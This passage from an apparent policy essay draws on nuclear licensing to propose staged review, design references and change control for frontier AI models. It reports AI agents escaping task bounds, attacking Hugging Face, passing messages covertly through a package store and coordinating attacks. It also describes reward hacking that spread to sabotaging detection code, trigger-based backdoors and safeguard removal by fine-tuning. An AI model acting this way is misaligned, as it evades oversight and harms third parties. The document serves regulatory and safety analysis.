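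OpenAI filled part of that gap in November with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. These changes make OpenAI's process look much more like staged permission for a reactor, although OpenAI still decides for itself whether a model has passed.

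### Where the review points would fall

An outside regulator could use similar stages. The table matches six possible review points with the nearest stages of a reactor project.

| AI review point | Nearest reactor stage | What a reviewer could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Before training starts | Design assessment and site licence | Security of the data centre, the training plan and the predicted abilities |
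| Before reinforcement learning with tools | Permission to load fuel | Tests of the partly trained model, the sandboxes and the monitoring |
| At intervals during that training | Staged start-up | Trends in cheating, attempts to escape and unauthorised communication |
| Before tests with safeguards off | A special test on a live reactor | Containment, limits on the test and who can stop it |
| Before internal deployment | Operation at the first site | Behaviour in practical work, staff access and the company's own controls |
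| Before external deployment | Operation at other sites | The product's safeguards and the limits on its use |

The review before training resembles Salvador's training authorisation. It can show whether the developer is ready to handle a dangerous model, but little about the model itself. Smaller models can provide some evidence in advance. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A small model is a useful prototype if the large one behaves roughly the same way, but OpenAI expects surprises at each new level of ability.

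Reviews during training might have prevented the July attack. When OpenAI later examined the records of a run that had helped produce the research model, it found that attempts to probe computers outside the task and serious cases of unauthorised communication had both increased as training went on. A reviewer who saw those trends in June could have stopped the model before it attempted ExploitGym. But OpenAI found them with monitors it had improved after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Without those monitors, a reviewer in June might have seen a few strange notes in a package store and no obvious trend.

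The tests also need their own review point. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on the July evaluations. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate was made in hindsight, but requiring monitors on every dangerous test would be an easy condition for a regulator to impose.

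Internal deployment can reveal problems that tests miss. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model the company had trained for long tasks. When a limited group inside the company used it, it failed in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and then restored limited use. Reactor operators raise power gradually for a similar reason, but they already have a detailed prediction of how the plant should behave at each level.

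It is also hard to say where a review point should fall during training. Loading fuel is a distinct event that an inspector can verify, but a model improves gradually, so a regulator has to choose a threshold. OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared thresholds that a developer could cross only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report on a Greek technology site. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the improvement from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

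### What would count as an AI site

A regulator that reviewed a model during training would still have to decide how much of the result applied to each later user. In reactor design assessment, how much of the result applies to a given site depends on the generic site envelope, which is the vendor's set of assumptions about earthquakes, weather and population. A vendor may take these assumptions from one actual site, but ONR must then reconsider whether its conclusions apply to other sites.

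The part that depends on the site becomes a set of assessment findings for the future licensee. ONR generally records a finding only if the generic case is already sufficient, more evidence will be needed later, and there is a good reason the vendor cannot supply it yet. For example, the site may have unusual ground, or the evidence may depend on how the operator organises its staff.

AI has no obvious equivalent of a reactor site. The closest physical match is the cloud host, the company whose data centre runs the model. It can protect the weights and cut off network access, and a reviewer could reasonably inspect it. But one data centre may serve a school, a drug company and a criminal at the same time, so a reviewer can learn little about the risk from its location.

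A business customer is a better candidate, because it decides which employees may use the model and who checks the results. But a bank might use the same model to translate letters and to move money, and approval of the first use shouldn't cover the second. The model's tools and purpose matter more than who the customer is. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise ties a safety case to a given context.

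A site licence covers both a place and the operator responsible for it, and the definition of an AI site must cover both too. The most workable definition is therefore one organisation's use of a model for a stated purpose, with stated tools and access. The cloud host would be a supplier whose security the organisation relies on. The developer's own use of the model would also be a site, and usually the first. An unfinished model on the developer's research network has computing power, tools and many other copies of itself to work with, often before the safeguards are ready. The July attack began at a developer's site, which a regime that treated only customers as sites would have overlooked.

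The definition puts duties on organisations that much of the work on AI safety cases leaves out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers developers of frontier systems but not companies that build products on those systems. In nuclear power, the licensee has final legal responsibility for safety, even if the vendor knows far more about the reactor.

### One model in a hospital

Suppose a regulator assesses a general model once, as run on the developer's own servers with its standard instructions, filters and monitoring. The regulator assumes that only named employees will use the model, that it can read documents but not change them, that it has no access to the open internet, and that a person will check its work before anyone acts on it. These assumptions are the equivalent of a reactor design's site envelope.

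A hospital wants the model to summarise patients' records and draft the letters they take home. This use fits the envelope, so the hospital does not have to investigate whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it still has to resolve the findings that depend on its own circumstances. The hospital and its findings are invented, but the reasons in the table are the six that ONR uses.

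| ONR's reason for leaving a matter until later | The hospital's finding |
|---|---|
| It needs information about the site | Test the model on the hospital's own records, including local abbreviations |
| It depends on the licensee's design choices | Decide which records the model may open, and show that it cannot open others |
| It concerns features particular to the operator | Check the connection to the hospital's old records system |
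| It depends on how the licensee is organised | Name the doctor who checks each letter, including at night |
| The plant must be partly built or in testing | Run the model alongside the existing process for a month without sending its letters |
| It needs more detail than a generic assessment can include | Review the final screens and instructions from the hospital's software supplier |

During the month of testing, the hospital might plant a false instruction in a referral letter, telling the model to leave out an allergy. If the model follows the instruction, the hospital can change how it handles outside documents or ask the developer for help. It can start using the system once it has resolved the problems found in testing. A bank that wanted the model to summarise loan applications could rely on the same generic assessment and test its own records and controls.

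The hospital could not resolve every question that the generic assessment might leave open. For example, it would have neither the staff nor the access to the weights to find out whether the model tries to get round restrictions on its access. Under ONR's approach, that question could not be left as an assessment finding, because the generic case would not be sufficient until it was resolved. The developer would have to resolve it before any hospital or bank relied on the assessment.

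Local changes that seem minor can also take the hospital outside the envelope. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and supporting software from its public products could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. These are the company's own preliminary results on one test, but if they are even roughly right, much of a product's safety can come from parts that a customer may be able to replace. If the hospital's supplier wrote its own instructions to make the letters friendlier, the original assessment might no longer apply.

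The hospital might later want the model to order blood tests without asking a doctor. The weights would be the same, but the assessment covered only a model that could read and draft. The regulator would have to consider the new use, much as ONR would if a reactor's owner chose a site with stronger earthquakes than the envelope allowed.

### Where the split breaks down

AI agents can cross the boundaries between organisations, whereas reactors mostly stay within their sites. In July, agents used one company's cloud service as a base for attacking another company, and agents on separate tasks shared what they had learned. One agent paused over whether it was allowed to attack Hugging Face, then continued after another agent posted the word "GO". Testing each agent alone would have missed this interaction. An AI regulator would need to examine how agents affect one another, as the Office for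 Nuclear Regulation does with reactor modules, but it would often lack a complete list of the agents a model might interact with.

Published weights are a harder problem. *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats publication as one form of deployment, alongside access through a developer's servers, but the two are very different for a regulator. A developer can require a hospital that uses its servers to keep the filters on, and can cut off access if it doesn't. It has no such control over someone who has downloaded the weights. In that case nobody has to accept the assessment findings, and the regulator may never learn that the site exists. The same problems arise if the weights are stolen.

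A regulator could still assess a model for publication by using the widest possible envelope. It would assume that some users are hostile, that they have removed every safeguard, and that they will find better ways to use the model over time. Under those assumptions, the developer could probably justify publication only by showing that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm in question. A model that needs its safeguards to be acceptably safe could not pass.

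A careful hospital might prefer published weights because it could run the model on its own computers and keep patients' records in the building. It could resolve all its assessment findings and operate the model more safely than many customers of a cloud service. But the developer cannot publish the weights only for careful hospitals, so the regulator would have to judge the release by what the least careful and most hostile users could do with it, even though this would sometimes frustrate the hospital.

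## Fixing the version under review

A hospital that relies on a regulator's assessment needs to know that it is using the system the regulator examined. It can't tell from the model's name alone, because a developer can change a filter or rewrite the standard instructions and keep selling the product under the same name. Reactor vendors also revise their designs constantly, so ONR makes them specify exactly which design they want assessed.

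### A list of documents with a date on it

The vendor freezes the design reference, the list of documents that defines the plant, at an agreed date called the design reference point. During initiation, ONR agrees to how the vendor will manage the list, and during fundamental assessment it agrees to the first freeze date. Design changes made after that date, even improvements, enter the assessment only if ONR accepts them.

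The safety case must match the design reference exactly. Suppose the frozen drawings show two cooling pumps, but the engineers who calculated the cooling system's reliability worked from a newer drawing with three. The frozen drawings and the calculation may both be free of errors, but nobody has shown that the plant with two pumps is safe. An inspector who samples the case could easily miss the mismatch, so the vendor needs a system to prevent such mismatches.

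The vendor records the current version of everything it has submitted as evidence in a separate list, the master document submission list. This list changes throughout the assessment, because the vendor revises old documents and writes new ones in response to ONR's questions. Each step has a cut-off date for new information, including answers to those questions, so that the case doesn't change while the inspectors are judging it.

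Before ONR publishes a result, the vendor updates the safety case and the design reference with its answers and any accepted design changes, and lists the promises it has not yet built into the design. ONR's result cites the design reference, the list of promises and the updated safety case, so a company that wants to build the reactor eight years later can find out exactly which design ONR assessed.

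### The BWRX-300 as it stood in March 2024

GE Vernova Hitachi fixed its BWRX-300 design as of March 2024 but continued developing the reactor for its projects in other countries, according to a statement from the regulators quoted in NEI Magazine. The company proposed no changes to the version under review during the fundamental assessment. When the regulators' questions suggested an improvement, the company added it to a plan for a future British project.

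ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the BWRX-300* (2025) records two exceptions to this freeze. The chapter on electrical power used a design reference from November 2024 that accounted for British power grids running at 50 hertz rather than the North American 60. The chapter on control and instrumentation used one from September 2024, because the company had made important changes to those systems since March. The assessment involved more than 280 documents, and the report identifies the nineteenth revision of the master list as the one to which ONR's conclusions apply.

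The company also opened an online "reading room", where ONR could see papers that the company and its customers had given to the American and Canadian regulators. These papers showed how the design had progressed since March 2024. The company did not formally submit them, so they went into a separate log instead of the master list, but they still affected ONR's judgement. The Canadian regulator had asked for more evidence about pipe breaks than the British safety case contained, and ONR took the work under way in Canada as a sign that the gap was not fundamental. That was sensible for a preliminary judgement, but it means ONR's confidence in the frozen design depended partly on work outside it.

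Freezing a design also makes it harder to combine the work of several regulators. The Canadian construction application of 2022 described an earlier version of the BWRX-300 than the one ONR assessed. The control systems were changing so quickly that no regulator had up-to-date information on them, and ONR had to organise a workshop where the company presented its latest version to everyone. The British and American AI institutes would have the same difficulty if a developer gave them versions of a model from different weeks of training.

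By the time ONR published its conclusions, the assessed version was 21 months old. A reactor design can stay frozen that long because construction hasn't started, but most frontier models would be obsolete by then. A freeze on the version of an AI model under review could last only weeks or a few months, and the developer would need to have its documents ready at the start.

### Identifying the weights

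The file of weights is the obvious candidate for an AI design reference. A regulator can identify it exactly with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and altering one digit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

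A regulator could record the hash of the weights it tested, recompute it a year later and know at once whether the file had changed. The developer could publish the hash, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. Reactor inspectors have no equivalent for a finished building, which they have to check against the drawings.

But an exact match between two files of weights leaves a great deal open about what the system can do.

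### One model with two scores

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, received two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test consists of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The scores differed mainly because of the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember.

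ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and, when a conversation grows long, compresses the earlier part, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

The two headline scores also came from different computing budgets. Astra scored 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter on the "high" reasoning setting and 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness on "max". On "max", it scored 98.6 per cent in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter and 35.2 per cent in the Standard harness, where its score on "low" was only 17.5 per cent. A reviewer therefore cannot test just one setting on the assumption that more computing always brings a higher score.

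The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. If the test had measured hacking instead of games, a regulator using only the Standard harness would have badly underestimated an ability that users could get for less money by turning on OpenAI's own features.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the same effect earlier, in GPT-5.6 Sol. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the official scores were too low, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its main point. The gap may be smaller on short tasks, which require less memory.

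Many reports soon confused the versions, comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only the second score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them.

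### One model in three products

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. They have different safeguards, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations with identical weights. The public can use Fable 5.1, which blocks risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in these fields, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1 to run Claude Security, which scans software for flaws and is open to all of the company's enterprise customers. A hash of the weights is therefore the same for all three products, even though their users and risks differ.

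Fable's protection against hacking works in two stages. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate model then examines the flagged conversations and helps decide whether to block them. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead.

The difference in ability is large. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in an old version of Firefox, though the test setup lacked some of the browser's usual defences. Fable's filters triggered so consistently during hacking tests that Anthropic considers Fable's ability nearly identical to Opus 4.8's and did not report separate results for it. That conclusion holds only if the filters still work when attackers try to get round them.

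Opus 4.8 is therefore part of Fable, and the reference would have to include it. When Anthropic tested the whole system in about 720 simulated scenarios, switching to other models made its behaviour slightly worse on several measures, because the replacement was sometimes less well aligned than the original. A reviewer who tested the main model and the filters separately would have missed this.

### What an AI reference would contain

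A useful AI reference would describe the whole deployed system. The table lists eight proposed parts and separates what a hash can identify from what a reviewer would have to read about and inspect.

| Part | What the reference records | What a hash can identify | What needs inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every version in service, including compressed copies | The files | Which machines run them |
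| Instructions | The standard text, and how the product adds details such as the date | The text and the software | Instructions that customers add |
| Tools | Each tool, and what it may read or change | The developer's own tool software | Outside services such as web search |
| Memory | What the system keeps between requests, and for how long | The software that stores and compresses it | The contents, which differ for each user |
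| Filters | The filter models, their settings and any replacement model | The files and settings | Exemptions for particular customers |
| Monitoring | The automatic monitors, and who answers their alerts | The monitors' files | Staffing, judgement and response times |
| Computing budget | The highest reasoning setting and the longest task | The settings | How many copies one user may run |
| Access rules | Who may use which configuration | The written policy | How staff vet applicants |

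A hash can be too strict a test of whether two models are the same. Providers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it costs less to run. The quantised file has a different hash even if the model's answers are almost the same, so the developer would have to list each quantised version and show that the test results apply to it.

A hash is not enough for the other parts, which depend on what staff do. It can show that nobody has altered the access policy since the assessment, but not whether staff apply the policy or simply approve every applicant. Monitoring also depends on the people who respond to the alerts, as OpenAI's tests in June showed. To check such practices, the regulator needs the methods ONR uses on licensees, including interviews, record checks and unannounced exercises.

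Memory is the hardest part to freeze. An assistant that has stored six months of a hospital's notes is no longer in the state the regulator tested, even if its software hasn't changed. The regulator could test it with a full memory as well as an empty one, and the reference could limit what it keeps. Agents may also store information in places nobody intended as memory. OpenAI's agents used a package store as a message board, and a reference would have listed that store as a tool rather than as memory.

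The web also changes every day, so a reference cannot list the pages a user's request will bring up next month. The reference can still name the search service and state that the model may read pages but not send anything, and the reviewer can test the system on pages that contain planted instructions.

The evidence should also be tied to a specific version of the system. Each test result should name the weights, harness, computing budget and safeguards used, as a reactor's master list names the version of each document. Anthropic's document does much of this, because each section states which configuration the company tested. But its analysis of the model's internal workings used an early copy from training, not the finished weights. Under ONR's rule that the safety case must match the design reference, Anthropic would have to repeat the analysis on the final version or show that the difference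 did not matter.

### Checking what customers receive

A developer could have one system assessed and then serve customers another, perhaps a cheaper copy. An inspector at the data centre can compute the hash of the stored weights, but this only shows that the right file is there. Some processors can also measure the software they load and sign the result with a key built into the chip, a technique called remote attestation. This links the file to a particular machine, but a company with thousands of machines could still send some customers' requests to other machines.

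Outsiders can test the answers instead. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them were statistically incompatible with the weights Meta had published. Quantisation or a configuration error could cause such a mismatch, so it does not prove fraud, but customers of those services were not getting quite the model advertised.

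Even an honest system may answer the same question differently each time, because models choose their words partly at random, so a reviewer has to compare patterns over many answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service with an authentic copy of the model that the reviewer runs. In simplified form, the reviewer sends a question to the service once and to the authentic copy many times, gives every answer a numerical score, and ranks the service's answer among the others. If the two models are the same, that answer is equally likely to land at any rank. Over many questions, ranks that cluster at the top or bottom indicate a different model. Zhu and colleagues tried the method on quantised models, models retrained to be harmful, hidden instructions that removed safeguards, and entirely different models.

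*One Token Is Enough* proposes a cheaper check that uses trivial questions with one-word answers. When asked to name a colour, one model might answer "blue" 60 per cent of the time and another 35 per cent. A set of such frequencies can serve as a model's fingerprint. Each question costs very little, so a regulator could check many services continuously.

A provider might also replace only some of the answers, which is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it:

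*excess surprise = (surprise of this answer − average surprise) ÷ standard deviation*

The average and standard deviation come from answers that the claimed model typically gives at a particular temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Honest providers may use different temperatures, so an answer that is unusual at one temperature may be ordinary at another. Some answers from a substitute model are unusual at every temperature, and the test checks for those.

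On 26 honest services, *API-TAIL* raised a false alarm in at most 6.9 per cent of audits. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and did worse in the other three. An alarm is therefore enough reason to investigate a company but not to punish it. If a regulator audited an honest service every month at the highest false-alarm rate, and the audits were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year would be 58 per cent. Repeating a suspicious audit would reduce both false alarms and missed substitutions. Three independent audits, each with a 69 per cent chance of detection, would all miss the substitution only about 3 per cent of the time.

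Those experiments used models whose weights anyone can download. Frontier developers mostly keep theirs private, so a regulator would need a reference copy, probably in the developer's own data centre, that the developer could not alter unnoticed. After checking the copy's hashes, the regulator could send the same questions to it and, through ordinary customer accounts, to the public service. Questions that resemble everyday use would make it harder for a dishonest developer to spot them and route them to the approved version.

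The copy would have to include the whole system. If a regulator compared Fable 5.1 with its main weights alone, every answer from Opus 4.8 would look like a substitution, although switching models is part of the product. Missing a real change would be more dangerous. An audit that asked only harmless questions about colours could miss the removal of the filters, because those questions never trigger them. The regulator would also have to send requests that the filters should block, and a developer could recognise many of those as tests.

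Sampling is also unlikely to expose a model that hides its abilities behind a password, because the auditor doesn't know the password. The regulator also can't learn from answers to an auditor's questions whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts overnight, so it has to send someone to the control room to check.

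## Changes to an approved model

Developers usually keep changing a model after they release it. They may fix a flaw within a week and retrain the model within a month. Some critics conclude that approval cannot work for AI, because developers can hardly improve a model if every change cancels its approval, but if no change does, the approval will soon rest on an assessment of a version that is no longer used.

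Nuclear regulators have dealt with a slower version of this problem for decades, because a reactor can run for sixty years and its owner changes it constantly. They allow changes without repeating the whole assessment each time. They require the owner to grade each change by the harm it could do, and they concentrate on those that could do serious harm. An AI regulator could do the same only if someone could tell in advance which changes those were.

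### How a British licensee changes its plant

Grading starts during design assessment, when ONR expects the vendor to sort its design changes by their possible effect on safety and security. ONR also expects the vendor to have a committee that oversees the sorting and a way of alerting ONR to significant changes.

Once the plant exists, a licence condition requires similar arrangements. Under ONR's *LC22*, an April 2026 guide for inspectors, almost any change can count as a modification, including a repair, a new procedure, a software update or a revision of the safety case. The guide describes four categories of modification. Category 1 changes could substantially increase the radiological risk if the licensee planned or carried them out badly, for example by exposing someone off the site to more than 5 millisieverts, roughly two years of natural background radiation in Britain. They usually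 need ONR's approval first. Category 2 changes could cause a significant hazard on the site but little outside it, and the licensee informs ONR of them under agreed procedures. Category 3 changes could do only minor harm, and ONR does not normally consider them. Category 4 changes could not affect nuclear safety.

The licensee has to grade each change as if no safety system would work. It can't use the existence of a backup pump to justify putting a new cooling pump in a low category, although ONR may allow some credit for a proven system that the change clearly doesn't affect. An AI developer following this rule would grade a change to its model as if the filters had failed.

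Small changes can also interact, so the licensee keeps a register of every current and planned modification, and inspectors check the combined effects. They also check that nobody has split a serious change into several minor ones. Under ONR's *LC20*, the companion guide for plants under construction, related changes should go into a single proposal where appropriate.

Construction rules are looser in that a licensee may adopt a design change before fully justifying it, because the nuclear risk does not arise until commissioning with radioactive material begins. An AI regulator could seldom allow this, because a retrained model can do harm as soon as it runs.

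### Departures from a certified American design

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out the grading of changes in the design certificate. The rule for the AP1000 reactor, which FindLaw reproduces, divides the design information into tiers. Tier 1 contains the main design descriptions and the tests that the finished plant must pass, and an owner needs an exemption to depart from it. Tier 2 contains the supporting detail, most of which the owner can change without NRC approval unless the change meets one of eight criteria.

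Four of the tests cover changes that would cause "more than a minimal increase" in how often a known accident happens, how likely important equipment is to malfunction, or how bad the consequences of either would be. Two more cover changes that could create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result. The owner also needs a licence amendment if the change would exceed or alter a design limit on a barrier that holds in radioactive material, or would replace a method used in the safety analysis. Some Tier 2 items are marked with an asterisk, and the owner must ask for approval to change them whatever the effect. This requirement expires for the dimensions of the main reactor buildings once the plant first reaches full power, but not for the type of coolant pump.

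The two AP1000 reactors at Vogtle in Georgia show how much a certified design can still change. The NRC approved 215 amendments, exemptions and similar requests for them between 2012 and 2022, according to Roberts's *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*. One of these, amendment 189, was for a repair to a pipe brace, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Got Right at Vogtle 3*.

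Some requests had little to do with safety. NRC's *Tier 1 and Tier 2\* Editorial and Consistency Changes* (2018) records an exemption and two licence amendments for changes to wording and consistency. In December 2017 the operator had asked the NRC for a licence condition that would let it assess departures from Tier 2\* items under the ordinary Tier 2 tests, in effect asking for permission in advance.

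Nist and Lopez-Santiago (2024), both NRC managers, concluded in *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* that their own agency had not unnecessarily delayed construction and had almost always decided requests by the date the licensee wanted. In July 2026 the NRC nevertheless proposed to loosen the rules, suggesting that some of Vogtle's Tier 1 requests "may not have been important to safety" (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

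The NRC's proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let owners depart from some Tier 1 descriptions without an exemption. They could also use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal, and adopt new methods of analysis without prior review if they have an acceptable programme for validating them. The NRC would then check the programme instead of each calculation. Comments closed on 31 August, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) puts the final rule in February 2027.

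An AI regulator could borrow most of the eight tests, especially the test of whether a change might create a kind of failure that the safety case does not cover. That test is hard to apply to a model that has had more training.

### Why the effects of training are hard to trace

At Vogtle, builders left parts of the gap between the reactor's main building and the annex next to it narrower than the certified minimum. The gap keeps the buildings from hitting each other in an earthquake. NRC (2021) describes a change to the requirement on one side, between elevations of 141 and 154 feet. Engineers can calculate how far each building would sway, and they don't need to check whether a narrower gap has affected the fuel.

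Further training adjusts the same weights that produce all of a model's other behaviour. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested how this affects safeguards. They fine-tuned two finished models, giving each a little more training on ten harmful examples, and then tried 330 harmful requests. The share of requests that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered harmfully rose from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent, after fine-tuning that cost less than 20 cents. For a small version of Meta's Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3 to 50 per cent.

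In that experiment the researchers were trying to break the safeguards. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, and the share of harmful responses still rose from 5.5 to about 32 per cent. Current models may resist this better. Developers can screen customers' examples for harmful material, but screening would not have caught the Alpaca examples, because they were harmless.

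Training can also spread misconduct to unrelated subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exercises whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming. About 20 per cent of its answers were hostile or harmful, including some that recommended enslaving humanity, while the original model gave almost no such answers. The researchers chose these questions partly because they drew out the effect, and on a broader set the rate was about 6 per cent.

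A second group of models was trained on the same insecure code, but in this training data the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Those models hardly misbehaved. A reviewer who read only the code in the two datasets would have found no difference. In another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when the question contained a trigger phrase, so it would have passed ordinary tests.

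Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in reinforcement learning, which developers use much more than these small fine-tuning runs. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's production training where cheating worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive and sabotage. When asked to help write software to detect such cheating, it tried to weaken the software 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations then made it behave well in them, but it still misbehaved on some tasks with tools, so a regulator that repeated only the conversational tests would have approved it.

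The researchers had supplied the cheating methods and picked vulnerable tasks, so the 12 per cent is not an estimate for commercial models. They also found that describing cheating as acceptable in the training instructions cut the broader misconduct by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples could largely undo the damage from narrow training. Retraining is therefore not always harmful or hard to reverse. But its worst side effects may have little to do with its purpose, so the developer has to test widely even after a small run.

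Applied literally, ONR's rule of assuming the worst would put nearly all training of a dangerous model in Category 1. A practical regulator would have to allow some training based on test results, and would need to know how reliable each test is.

### Four ways an approved model can change

Scheduled releases are the easiest changes to control, because the developer knows the date and can prepare the evidence. If the new version has its own name, customers also know to repeat their local checks.

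Developers also update models without announcing it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI changed the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT without announcing it in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. The model began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. The update combined several adjustments, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each adjustment had looked beneficial separately, but that together they might have caused the flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

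Customers can also change a model if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service or publishes the weights. With a service, the developer can test each customer's version before switching it on, but nobody can do that for versions made from published weights.

Learning during use is the least visible kind of change. In most commercial systems, it changes the memory, because the weights stay fixed. Shuai Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after it built up a memory of earlier tasks. Such changes happen without a new release, so the developer has to test the system periodically.

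### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA has the most developed approach to changes in products that learn. Since December 2022, American law has let it approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, describes three parts of such a plan.

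The manufacturer first lists the changes it intends to make. The FDA wants a limited number, each specific enough to test. A company whose software monitors intensive-care patients might ask to retrain it on data from more hospitals, so that it raises fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. The manufacturer also states in the list whether updates will be automatic and whether every hospital will get the same updates.

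The plan then sets out a protocol for making the changes. The manufacturer explains how it will collect data and keep test data separate from training data, how it will retrain the software, what scores the new version must reach, and how it will tell users. If a version misses a required score, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan.

The last part is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It must also cover how one change affects another and what happens if the manufacturer makes all of them. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to assess the combined effect of the changes in its GPT-4o update.

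The device must stay within its intended use. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer generally needs a new application to change the plan itself. These limits suit a device with one job, such as detecting emergencies, because doctors can agree on what counts as a missed emergency. No single measure covers a general-purpose model, and a good result on accounting tasks would not show that retraining had left its other behaviour unchanged.

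A pre-authorised plan for a frontier model would therefore have to permit a narrower range of changes and require a wider range of tests. It could cover new filters, compressed copies and small repairs, but it could not sensibly cover "more reinforcement learning", because the developer cannot describe the result beforehand. *Certified Safe* proposes issuing "instructions for continued safety" with each approved model, and these could include a change plan.

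### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Once this rule applies, a provider that makes a "substantial modification" must repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning on the market, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

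The definition covers a change only if it is unplanned and affects compliance, so trivial repairs require nothing further. But the provider usually decides whether a change affects compliance, and its tests can miss problems, as when a version of GPT-4o that flattered users passed OpenAI's tests.

Different rules apply to general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model that its developer trains further is still the same model, and the developer's duties continue throughout its life. A developer that follows the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act also updates its safety report when it has reason to think its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

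Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25. At the time, the Commission expected few modifications to reach it.

The threshold is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and Qi's ten examples amounted to a few thousand. By a rough calculation, even with several passes through the examples, the training that raised harmful answers to 50 per cent used less than a ten-millionth of the computing needed to trigger the duties. A regulator should therefore not use the threshold to decide which changes need testing. It only determines who counts as a provider, and a lower one might impose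 a frontier developer's paperwork on every small firm that customised a model.

### California's rule for modified models

SB 53 applies to the developer's own updates. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes information such as the model's intended uses and restrictions on its use. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

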